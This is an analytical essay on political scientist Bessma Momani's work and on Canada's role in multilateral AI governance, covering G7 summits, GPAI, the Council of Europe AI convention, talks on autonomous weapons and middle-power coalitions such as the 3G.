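# Bessma Momani on Canada's role in multilateral AI governance

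## Momani's work and Canada's part in AI diplomacy

Bessma Momani is a Canadian political scientist who writes about international institutions, security and the Middle East. She is a full professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in the same city. She writes about AI mostly in connection with war, surveillance and disinformation.

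Since 2018 Canada has put considerable diplomatic effort into multilateral AI governance, the binding or voluntary rules and institutions that many states agree on for AI. Much of that effort has gone through the G7, an informal group of seven large advanced democracies whose presidency rotates each year. Canada also founded a research body with France and signed a European treaty on AI. Momani's list of publications has no title on these efforts, but it includes a fair amount on how Canada behaves in older institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

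### Momani's posts and publications

Momani has held several posts that brought her close to the officials who make Canadian foreign and defence policy. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she directed the Defence and Security Foresight Group, a research network, from 2019 to 2022, and was a visiting scholar at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, in 2021. She also sat on a group that advised the public safety department on how open the national security agencies should be. In spring 2022, consistent with the Government of Canada's *Minister Sajjan announces appointment of new board chairperson and governors* (2022), she joined the board of the International Development Research Centre, a federal corporation that funds research in developing countries.

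Open Canada's *Bessma Momani*, the newer of the two biographies, lists the professorship, the CIGI fellowship and the research centre seat as current. It also lists a 2026 fellowship at the NATO Defence College. The CV lists an associate vice-presidency at Waterloo as ongoing, but Open Canada lists it as a past role. None of these positions was in AI policy.

Momani's publications focus heavily on finance and the Middle East. Of the 54 journal articles in the CV, 15 have the IMF in their titles. Momani has also written about the G20, and most of the newspaper columns concern Arab politics, Iran, Turkey or the Gulf. A smaller group of publications on technology starts with a 2011 column on the morality of robotic warfare, written with H. Roff. Later titles cover Chinese investment in digital infrastructure (2019), surveillance after Covid-19 (2020), the "duality of technology" in geopolitics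 (2024, with Gitanjali Adlakha) and digital disinformation (2024, with Shelly Ghai Bajaj). In 2022 Momani co-edited a CIGI essay series on automated warfare. No title deals with Canada's part in multilateral AI governance.

That gap limits what anyone can attribute to her. Momani has published on AI in war and, separately, on how states pursue their interests in international bodies. Any view attributed to her on what Ottawa should do about AI at the G7 has to be inferred from the two. Edited volumes also need some care, since an editor may not agree with an essay she commissions. The latest op-ed in the CV dates from January 2025, before the G7 summit Canada hosted that June and well before Ottawa released its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The CV therefore doesn't show what she may have thought about either.

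### Why a middle power wants forums

Canada usually describes itself as a middle power, a state too small to dominate world politics alone but able to shape it through diplomacy and coalitions. Its size is an acute problem in AI, where the leading developers are American, China is their main rival, and decisions in Washington and Beijing affect Canadian users whatever Ottawa thinks of them. The Logic quoted Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, as saying that "Canada can't regulate alone" while the United States and China reject new rules. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Branka Marijan, another CIGI senior fellow, makes the common argument that Canada will probably not lead through scale but can lead by building coalitions and working out practical rules.

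Membership in a forum lets Canadian officials debate draft texts, and holding the presidency lets them set the agenda, as Canada has done at two G7 summits since AI became a topic there. When large forums stall, states can also form an issue-based coalition, a group that cooperates on one problem without a standing alliance or a general programme.

John Kirton, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, disputes the label "middle power" for Canada. In *G7 Principal Power Canada Shaping Global Order* (2026), he argues that Canada is a "principal power" that does not need to band together with middle powers to thrive. This view looks strongest in the G7, where Canada is one of seven members and takes its turn as host.

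### Treaties, codes and standards

What a country gains from an agreement depends largely on the agreement's legal form. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Governments sign first, which commits them only to not defeating the treaty's purpose before ratification. In Canada, the cabinet then ratifies the treaty, and legislatures must act wherever domestic law has to change.

Voluntary codes are not legally binding. A company or government that announces it will follow one and then fails to do so faces only embarrassment, and only if someone checks. The statements that leaders issue at summits are similarly political promises that no court enforces.

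Technical standards are specifications that experts agree on for building, testing and documenting AI systems. They start out voluntary too, mostly in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But once a law or contract refers to them, a company that wants the sale has to comply. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, could become a condition of a government tender without any parliament voting on it. World Trade Organization rules also make standards more binding, because they require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A commentator quoted in Medicine Hat News (2025) called standards unglamorous, but also one of the levers Canada has traditionally used to gain "outsized influence" in technology.

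Common standards help with interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems and rules to work together. A Canadian firm saves a good deal of work if it can document its model once, in a form that both Japan and the European Union accept. AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run and control the computing, data and models it depends on, can make interoperability harder. Marijan warns that countries pursuing sovereignty may end up with incompatible technical systems, which is a particular worry for allies who share intelligence.

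### From Charlevoix to Hiroshima

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI in 2018, at the Charlevoix summit in Quebec, under Canada's presidency. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 24 of them, nearly all in the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. He finds that 21 dealt with risks and eight promoted gender equality. The leaders committed to safeguarding privacy, supporting retraining for people whose jobs might change, involving women in developing AI, and encouraging industry to improve digital security through voluntary codes and standards. The wording is mostly soft ("promote", "encourage", "support"), and none of the text was binding. Kirton describes Donald Trump as fully on board, although Trump withdrew his endorsement of the summit's main communiqué within hours of leaving.

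The more durable result was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body for research and advice on responsible AI. After Charlevoix, Canada and France planned an international panel of AI experts, and in June 2020 they launched GPAI with 13 other founding members. The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world’s government AI lab* traces GPAI to the Canadian presidency and mentions data governance and the future of work among its subjects. GPAI's two original centres of expertise were in Montreal and Paris, and the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, housed its secretariat.

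GPAI never had the power to make rules. Its members subscribed to the OECD's AI principles, a non-binding recommendation from 2019, and its experts produced reports and pilot projects. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in a single partnership that kept the GPAI name. The merger gave the work a larger permanent staff. It was probably also a loss for Canada, because a programme inside the OECD is less recognisable as a Canadian and French creation than a separate organisation.

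Meanwhile the G7 leaders had largely lost interest. Kirton finds two AI commitments in the four years from 2019 to 2022.

Japan revived the subject in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI famous. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. They also named interoperability between countries' approaches as an aim. By the end of October, this Hiroshima AI Process had produced guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code calls on developers to look for risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, protect the systems against theft and tampering, and help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible.

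All of it is voluntary. In 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, through which companies publish answers about how they apply the code. Outsiders can now compare companies' answers, which improves on a pledge alone, but companies face no penalty for poor answers. Japan led the effort, and Canada took part as a G7 member and endorsed the result.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The only text in this history that can bind states came from outside the G7. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Canada, which has observer status at the Council, helped to negotiate the convention, as did the United States and Japan. Canada signed it on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit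 also showed how much agreement had weakened, as the United States and Britain refused a joint statement that, by Kirton's count, 62 countries accepted, along with the European Union and the African Union.

States that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout their life cycle, and must give people remedies when a system violates their rights. The duties are strictest for public authorities and companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each state may either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through other measures. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Canada's signature alone does not bind it to these duties.

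The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Much of Momani's writing on AI concerns these defence and security uses.

### Kananaskis

Canada next hosted the G7 in June 2025, at Kananaskis in Alberta. The leaders still spoke of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", but the emphasis of their statement had shifted to prosperity, and above all to getting governments and small businesses to use AI. Kirton counts 47 AI commitments in the statement, only eight of which recognised any risk. The Logic observed that the summit produced no major new initiative on governance or rules. The follow-up was practical and modest. In October, energy and environment ministers meeting in Toronto agreed a work plan on AI and energy, and the OECD prepared a paper on AI adoption by small firms for a ministers' meeting in Montreal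 that December.

Kirton concludes that Canada has led the G7's governance of AI, and with it the world's, since 2018. His figures partly support this, because Canada's two summits made about three quarters of all G7 summit commitments on AI, if those on quantum computing are included. But counting commitments treats a promise to encourage something as equal to the founding of an institution. Judged by their results, Charlevoix and Hiroshima seem more important for AI governance than Kananaskis, which made the most commitments.

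Kirton's 2025 paper reports that governments' compliance with AI commitments averaged 92%, but his group assessed only four, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Half a year later, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put compliance at 74% for AI and quantum commitments together, and at 91% for the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis. The figures cover different sets of commitments, so they need not conflict. They suggest that governments usually do something about their commitments, but many of them require little, so the figures fall well short of showing that a summit statement can substitute for law.

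### Evian and the question of access

The G7 met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after a dispute over access to AI models. On 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar all non-Americans from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the company could comply only by suspending the models for every customer. On the way to the summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and he told an audience in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". He had already said in January, in a Davos speech that appears in *G7 France*, that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers"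 (giant cloud companies).

At Evian, the leaders held a working session with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smaller companies, including Canada's Cohere, also attended. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on the United States. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

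Little of this was put in writing. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI (the most capable models). In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities further, ask a group of cyber experts to share more information, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They do not promise access. Bitter adds that the leaders agreed to share data and to work towards common standards for assessing AI models, which could matter more in time if standards bodies take it up.

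The episode fits poorly with the idea of Canada as a principal power. A single order from Washington had cut Canadians off from two leading models, and G7 membership gave Ottawa no means of reversing it. Membership did give Carney a seat at a meeting with the American president and the companies' chief executives within a week of the order. China, the other country with leading models, was not at the meeting. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then set the agenda for any further G7 talks about access to its own models.

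## Momani on military AI and the security risks of technology

Momani's most sustained work on AI concerns its use in war. In May 2021 she and Jean-François Bélanger, a fellow political scientist at Waterloo, began a series of six webinars with the university's AI institute. They then edited a collection of essays on the same theme with Aaron Shull of CIGI, which published the essays on 28 November 2022. In 2023 students from the project wrote nine policy briefs, several addressed to the Canadian government.

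The webinars started from the premise that AI in warfare "is here to stay". According to the programme, University of Waterloo's *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the question was no longer whether to automate war but what AI-backed war would look like. The organisers also assumed that military AI will sometimes fail. Their example was a system that correctly identifies a tank or a boat 95% of the time, which leaves about 50 errors in every thousand identifications. People find these errors hard to predict because the reasons for them are often counterintuitive. This raises the question of who is responsible for an error if the officer in charge doesn't understand the system. The programme is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of Momani's own opinion. She moderated the first panel, and the University of Waterloo's announcement listed an adviser from the defence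 department and a historian from the Canadian Forces College among its speakers.

### What the editors argued and what they reported

The introduction to the essay series mostly summarises the contributors' essays. Only part of it can count as Momani's own view, which she shares with two co-authors.

Momani, Shull and Bélanger begin *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* with an essay by Alex Wilner on deterrence, the practice of dissuading an opponent by threatening to punish or defeat an attack. They then turn to James Rogers, who thinks Ukraine's drone strikes on a much larger Russian army should be a warning to Western militaries. The editors themselves add that drones have spread from states to armed groups, and they expect that newer weapons may also reach terrorists, criminal gangs and militants. They think future wars are likely to be drone wars, whether or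 not the drones are autonomous. If they are right, an agreement among only the most advanced armed forces would not cover many of the eventual users.

Eleonore Pauwels writes that an attacker can tamper with a biometric database, genetic records or the satellite images that commanders rely on without crossing the threshold of armed conflict. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no agreed definition of a cyberattack, so it is unclear which rules apply.

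Rebecca Crootof's essay on accountability argues that new weapons separate a person's decision from its effects in time, place and agency, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful strike. But Crootof also finds that the law has long provided little accountability for unintended civilian harm, with or without AI. The editors seem to share the conclusion that such harm can be catastrophic and still lawful, and that civilians need new accountability mechanisms.

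Branka Marijan's essay rejects the idea that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, would spare civilians. The editors agree at least that AI is fragile and can behave unexpectedly. Marijan wants regulations that require a certain level of human control, partly because AI probably won't surpass human judgment for decades. That forecast looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2022, but the case for human control doesn't have to depend on it, because Marijan also raises two problems that more capable systems would not remove. In an interview for the CDA Institute's *Overcoming the Challenges of Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Marijan argues that armies have often used precise weapons carelessly, and that precision doesn't determine whether a target is legitimate.

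The introduction also recommends monitoring arms exports to states that would use the weapons under looser command. This recommendation follows the summary of Marijan's essay and could be Marijan's or the editors'. All of this advice would apply to any government with an army or an arms industry.

The student briefs are more specific about Canada. Dragusin (2023), in *Mapping the Path to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Canada*, argues that armies and armed groups can turn harmless-looking commercial AI to violent uses, so the federal government should watch what Canadian companies export. Because international talks have stagnated, Dragusin would start with domestic regulation designed to work across North America. Dragusin would limit talks with a reluctant Washington to particular Canadian concerns, such as AI exports to the United States. The defence department funded the brief,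 but the recommendations are Dragusin's, not Momani's. Domestic regulation has since proved slow too, as the AI bill Dragusin hoped to build on died in Parliament in January 2025.

### The advantage of removing the human

The most important idea for multilateral rules comes from Wilner's essay. States disagree about how much autonomy to allow a weapon in a conflict, and those most willing to take humans out of the decision loop could gain a strategic advantage over more careful ones, because they can act sooner if they don't wait for a person to approve each strike.

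A simple model shows why this makes restraint difficult. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a human in the loop. Each outcome has a value for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's value listed first. These values are illustrative and do not come from Wilner.

| | B keeps humans | B removes humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes humans** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

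If B keeps its humans, A gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B removes its humans, A gets 2 by removing its own and 1, the worst result in the table, by keeping them. So A does better by removing humans whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both end up with 2, although they could have had 3 if both had kept their humans.

A joint rule could raise both states' payoffs from 2 to 3 if breaking it carries a penalty. Cheating always gains a state one point, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to be greater than one. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be greater than two. Detection is likely to be the weak point. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone can fly with or without a human approval step, and a software update may be enough to switch between them.

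The model also assumes that the advantage is real. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. If autonomous weapons hit the wrong targets or start unwanted fights, removing humans while the rival keeps them might be worth only 2.5. Each state would then prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to do the same, and voluntary measures such as shared testing methods, notice of exercises and a hotline might achieve much of what a treaty would. Much of the dispute over binding rules depends on which of these situations is closer to the truth, and nobody has good evidence from a war between two well-equipped AI powers.

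Momani and colleagues attribute the dilemma to Wilner, and the case for a joint rule is an inference from it. In their summary, Wilner is fairly pessimistic about global governance because states' views on regulation and ethics differ so much. Wilner also expects large gaps in technology to hinder interoperability among allies. Canada would probably face the dilemma in this form first. If American air defences fire at machine speed while Canadian ones wait for an officer's approval, the two countries will find it harder to run NORAD, their joint air-defence command. Ottawa would then feel pressure from its closest ally, as well as from its adversaries, to drop the approval step.

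### From robots to networks

The other technology titles in Momani's CV show her subject widening from weapons to civilian systems that matter for security. The 2011 column on robotic warfare concerned particular weapons and the people who use them. Her 2019 piece for the Brookings Doha Centre, "Chinese investments in digital infrastructure are a cause for concern", has the only title in the group that takes a position. It appeared in a collection on China and the Middle East, so it is not advice about Canada's own networks. Ottawa decided in 2022 to exclude the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE from those networks.

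In the 2020 piece on surveillance, the concern extended beyond foreign powers to democratic governments, which were also collecting health and location data. In June 2021 Momani spoke on a panel called "Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liberties", and the same year she and Bélanger published a chapter on the politics of protecting critical infrastructure. The 2024 chapter on the "duality" of technology appeared in a book about "invisible disruptors" of security. "Duality" probably refers to technology that serves both helpful and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Her CV now also lists a forthcoming article with Michele Mosca on quantum technologies in defence and intelligence.

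These titles show what Momani wrote about over 13 years, but much less of what she concluded. They suggest that she treats military AI as part of a larger security problem that includes networks, data and the companies that supply them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of that problem. Momani also knows the defence department well. Her CV lists just over $1 million in grants from it since 2016, mostly for the research network she directed.

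### Canada and the Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The group produced a "rolling text", a draft that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. The legal scholar Craig Martin reports in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that in September 2025, 42 states wanted to negotiate from this text. By March 2026 more than 70 did, over half of the convention's members.

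Canada has kept to what Martin calls "studied ambiguity". It has expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and submitted working papers to the experts on algorithmic bias and on how the laws of war could structure regulation. But it has avoided backing negotiations on new binding obligations and put no meaningful limits on its own military's use of AI. Dragusin notes that the foreign minister's 2019 instructions included support for a ban, which the government never acted on and did not repeat when the minister changed. Martin considers Canada's caution understandable but thinks the country should now support the rolling text, which already matches its stated positions on human control and humanitarian law.

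The talks ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but states left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Canada was not among the seven countries that had proposed opening negotiations, which ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

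This outcome is roughly what we would expect from Wilner's dilemma. Major arms producers resisted binding rules, and much of the support for them came from countries that would give up little. The fit is imperfect because Russia obstructs UN diplomacy for many reasons besides drones.

CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, published *Governing Military AI: A Test of Canadian Middle-Power Statecraft* (2026) two days before the talks ended. Canada's result so far is modest. Several countries of similar or smaller weight signed a proposal, but Canada did not, although it had contributed expert papers for years. The missing signature doesn't show what Canadian diplomats argued in private, and they can still contribute during the two remaining years of drafting.

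### Rules without the military powers

Critics of a binding treaty can point out that the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay out. The treaty would then restrain only the states that least need restraining and could leave them at a disadvantage in a war. In the table above, those states would be choosing the outcome worth 1.

Supporters often answer by citing the ban on anti-personnel mines. When talks under the same convention produced only partial limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet open trade in the mines largely ended. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons. But the precedent weakened in 2025, when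 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Mines were also marginal to the great powers' military plans, while autonomy may become central.

Shared danger is a better reason to expect some cooperation from the military powers themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks of using AI in the nuclear domain. No government gains from a war started by a software fault, so rivals can agree on precautions even while they compete. Since 2023, the United States has promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which about 60 countries have endorsed. Canada helps to lead its working group on accountability, the subject of CIGI's *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use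 of AI*. That work bears directly on the gap Crootof identified and could produce usable standards for testing and command responsibility, but it cannot stop a state that decides the advantage is worth the risk.

Ottawa can do both. Supporting a binding text inside the convention would be fairly easy, since Washington can block any result it dislikes. Joining a treaty negotiated outside the convention would be harder, because it could bind Canadian forces to rules that their American partners in NORAD had rejected.

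## Momani on middle-power coalitions and international forums

Momani has no known statements from 2023 to 2026 on the G7's AI work, GPAI, Canada's AI strategy, AI regulation or technical standards. Some may exist, because she often speaks on Canadian television and radio, and her CV lists the networks but not the individual interviews. The closest text is a 2024 CIGI report on the future of the world order, which she wrote with four other people and which covers AI among many other topics. Her other views on international forums come from work on foreign policy and economic institutions.

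### From alliances to isolation

In November 2021 CIGI published Momani's *International Security* in a series on rethinking Canada's national security strategy. Momani (2021) recommends "a well-formulated and independent foreign policy strategy". This independence seems compatible with close ties to the United States, since she also wants Canada to help modernise the North Warning System, the two countries' joint radar line. She concludes from the talks that produced the new North American trade agreement that Canadians need close contact with a wide range of American political actors, not only the White House.

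Her reasons are rising geopolitical tension, the conduct of China and Russia, and pressure on an international order that Canada helped to design after 1945. She counts the G7 and the G20 among Canada's important engagements, along with NORAD and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But she warns that domestic forces were still pushing the United States towards an "America-first" policy, even with Joe Biden in office. Canada would therefore have to invest in working out what it wants to do in the world, which membership of the right forums doesn't settle.

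Two years later the tone was much harsher. *Canada is alone in the world*, a Globe and Mail column by Beatty, Momani and Nossal (2023), began with two embarrassments from that autumn. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had accused Indian officials of being behind the murder of a Canadian citizen in British Columbia, and Canada's allies gave him little support because they wanted closer ties with India. Then members of Parliament stood to applaud a Waffen-SS veteran during a visit by Ukraine's president, which helped Russian propaganda.

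The three authors blame complacency, which they trace to Canada's long protection by the United States. They say governments spent as little as they could on diplomacy and defence, used foreign policy to win votes, and offered "ear-candy sound bites" instead of doing difficult policy work. Momani had made a similar complaint in the same newspaper in December 2018, in a column whose title dismissed cancelling Canada's arms deal with Saudi Arabia as "merely" a "feel-good measure". The 2023 column also warned that Donald Trump might return to power in January 2025 and that Canada was not taking such shifts seriously.

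The column proposes a domestic remedy, in which Canada honestly assesses how it performs abroad and then commits the work and the money. It doesn't mention AI or, despite its headline, propose a coalition. Its account of the quarrel with India is a warning about coalitions. Canada's friends shared its values but had their own plans for India, and they stayed quiet. A group of middle powers that depend on American chips and models could easily do the same if one of them fell out with Washington over AI.

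### AI in the 2024 scenarios

*Scenarios of Evolving Global Order* (Samson, Kalash et al. 2024) describes five directions the world might take. States might reform the present institutions, replace them or split into blocs. The system might also decay into disorder, or a shock such as climate change or a digital breakthrough might transform it. Momani is the last of the five authors listed. The first, Paul Samson, is CIGI's president and once co-chaired a G20 working group. The report can't be treated as Momani's advice to Ottawa, because nothing indicates who wrote which passage, and the authors say they are not making predictions and do not rank the scenarios by likelihood.

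One of the paper's two routes to reform is a coalition of middle powers. The United States and China both gain from open trade, the authors argue, but could keep many of those gains through bilateral and regional deals. Small and medium-sized economies have no such alternative, so they have a stronger motive to repair the common rules. If Washington won't lead, the other six G7 members might join with other wealthy democracies and a number of developing countries. They would try to reform economic institutions, because the authors see no path to reforming security ones.

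Such a coalition would have to make concessions to win support. Samson and colleagues expect developing countries to want a fairer share of votes at the IMF and an end to discriminatory practices in world trade. The reforms might also include updated mandates for the International Telecommunication Union and organisations responsible for digital governance, which is the closest this scenario comes to AI rules. Even then, the authors think it may take a crisis before governments act.

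They suggest that weighted voting at the IMF and the World Bank may offer a way around the consensus rule that blocks change at the World Trade Organization. This looks optimistic for the IMF, where amending the founding articles or raising members' quotas takes 85% of the votes. The United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block either on its own. The other route to reform is for the six to try to persuade the United States to lead, but the authors concede that American domestic politics would probably matter more than anything the six said.

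The scenario of digital breakthroughs covers AI most fully. In it, three AI "ecosystems" form: an American one led by companies, a Chinese one under state control, and a European one built around regulation. Without global norms, they do not converge. Their systems work together poorly, trade runs into "digital borders", and developing countries have to align with one ecosystem and accept features they may not want. Large technology companies shape standards, data rules and trade policy without being accountable to anyone.

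Canada leads none of the three. In the scenario of rival blocs, the authors imagine Washington offering Canada and Mexico a "take it or leave it" trade arrangement that also integrates services and data. Together, the two scenarios imply that Canada would probably end up inside the American ecosystem on terms it had little part in setting, though the authors do not draw that conclusion. They describe the harm that the absence of a global framework would cause but do not propose a design for one.

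Analysts have since written scenarios specifically about AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, describes four possible futures for middle powers.

### The 3G and the G20

Momani's most direct work on coalitions is about finance. In 2014 she and Andrew Cooper, a colleague at Waterloo, published "Rebalancing the G20 from efficiency to legitimacy" in the journal *Global Governance*, about the Global Governance Group (3G), a coalition of small and medium-sized states outside the G20. They presented a policy brief of the same name at Singapore's mission to the United Nations that July, according to a notice from the University of Waterloo (2014). Singapore had convened the 3G, so the audience was probably friendly. As the title indicates, they argue that the G20 had favoured speed and that the 3G pushed it towards wider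 acceptance. Cooper was the sole author of other articles about the group, and Momani may not share the reasoning in them.

The G20 started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers. In November 2008, with banks failing, George W. Bush brought its leaders together in Washington, and within a year they had declared it the main forum for economic cooperation. Its members had chosen themselves, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The G20 and the Small States* points out that Singapore and Switzerland had no seat even though they host some of the world's major financial centres.

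*The Global Governance Group* (2010), a Singaporean working paper, mentions that one of the G20's key decisions had hurt Singapore, which was excluded from the G20. This was probably the campaign against tax havens at the London summit of April 2009, when leaders threatened sanctions and the OECD published a list of places that had not yet put the agreed tax standard into practice. The list included Singapore, Switzerland and Luxembourg, which all joined the 3G.

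Singapore began convening the Global Governance Group in July 2009. It had 23 members by the following March and 28 by October 2010, including Chile, Finland, Jamaica, Qatar, Rwanda, Switzerland and the Philippines (Global Governance Group, 2014). Cooper, in *The Global Governance Group/3G Initiative*, asks whether to regard it as solidarity among small states or as a mixed coalition. The second seems closer, since Rwanda and Monaco had little in common apart from their size and their absence from the G20.

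Other outsiders reacted differently. Cooper (2014), in *The G20 and Contested Global Governance*, notes that a left-wing alliance of Latin American governments rejected the G20 outright, while the foreign minister of Norway, a plausible candidate for membership, called it "a grouping without international legitimacy". The 3G accepted that the G20 would keep meeting and tried to get its own members' interests heard there.

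RSIS (2010), a Singaporean school of international studies, summarises the 3G's modest requests as a G20 that is consultative, inclusive and transparent. The group formed out of worry that the G20 would displace the UN, according to Global Issues' *G20 Big Powers Under Scrutiny by Smaller Nations* (2010). Days before the G20 met in Toronto, Singapore's UN ambassador, Vanu Gopala Menon, told IPS that he wanted the G20 and the UN membership to engage with each other (*Smaller Nations Fear Marginalisation by Elite G20*, 2010). Canada hosted that meeting, and so was one of the governments the 3G was petitioning.

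The most useful request was for "variable geometry", meaning that the participants should change with the subject. For example, a country with a large banking sector would join a discussion of bank rules even if it stayed out of everything else.

The 3G won some of what it wanted. Singapore attended the Seoul summit in November 2010, where leaders also agreed on principles for inviting non-members. Australia invited Singapore and New Zealand to Brisbane in 2014, and the 3G expected the Australians to brief the UN membership afterwards. Cooper concludes that the small states gained "some degree of access". None gained a permanent seat, and each new host could decide whom to invite. The coalition's influence is also hard to judge, because Australia had its own reasons to invite two neighbours.

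### Efficiency and legitimacy

A forum is efficient if its members can quickly agree on a text with substance. It is legitimate if the people and states it affects have good reason to accept the result. Cooper (2012), in *The Group of Twenty*, uses a common division of legitimacy into input legitimacy, which depends on who takes part, and output legitimacy, which depends on how well the results serve those affected.

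Larger groups find it harder to agree on a text. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others, and one objection blocks the text. A group of seven would then agree 87% of the time, a group of twenty 67%, and all 193 members of the UN about 2%. The 2% chance of objecting is invented, and real governments object in blocs or water a text down instead of blocking it, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

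Broader membership can also make a forum more effective. Subacchi and Pickford, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, see a clear trade-off between the G20's efficiency and its legitimacy. Yet they argue that a more representative G20 could get more done, though they accept that extra members might slow it down at first. The 3G based its case on implementation. The G20 could agree on tax rules quickly, but the rules would work only if places like Singapore and Switzerland applied them.

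Momani has not applied this trade-off to AI, so the comparison is an inference from the 3G case. The G7 contains under 4% of the UN's members and about a tenth of the world's people. Kenya and Indonesia, for example, have no say in the code of conduct that the G7 wrote for AI developers, although their citizens use the same models. The G20 includes more countries, but the G7 Research Group found that only five of the 195 commitments from the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025 concerned AI, and that most of those five were unambitious and focused on Africa. The research group concludes that AI governance at the highest level depends on the G7.

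But small clubs don't always use their advantage. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, fault the Kananaskis talks for mostly leaving out the governance of leading AI models. One reluctant member can also reduce the chance of agreement more than a dozen extra willing ones. If one of the seven has a 50% chance of objecting and the others each have a 2% chance, the chance of agreement falls to 44%, well below the 67% for twenty willing states. This favours the coalition without Washington that Samson and colleagues imagined, though the twenty would be agreeing on rules for models mostly built elsewhere.

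Variable geometry, in which different countries work together on different issues, might ease the problem. Countries where many people label training data could join talks on labour conditions, and countries that host data centres could join talks on energy. Canada may be open to the idea, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* presents issue-based coalitions as part of the approach that Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, now explains abroad.

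### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 3G could take its concerns to the people who made the decisions, because G20 governments controlled the banking rules and tax sanctions that worried its members. In AI, a few companies decide what to train and release. Raising concerns at the G7 would not reach the Chinese government, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it would not restrain the US government either.

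Outsiders also have less to withhold. The G20 needed Singapore to apply the group's tax rules, but a company training a frontier model needs something comparable only from the few governments that supply chips, chipmaking equipment or large amounts of power. The comparison works better for rules on how people use AI, such as in hiring, policing or elections, because every state has to enforce those rules at home and can refuse.

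Pooling resources might give middle powers some of the leverage they lack. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". To do so, they would need shared computing capacity, joint purchasing or something else that a company or a superpower would not want to lose. The 3G never had to build anything like this because it only wanted its views to be heard.

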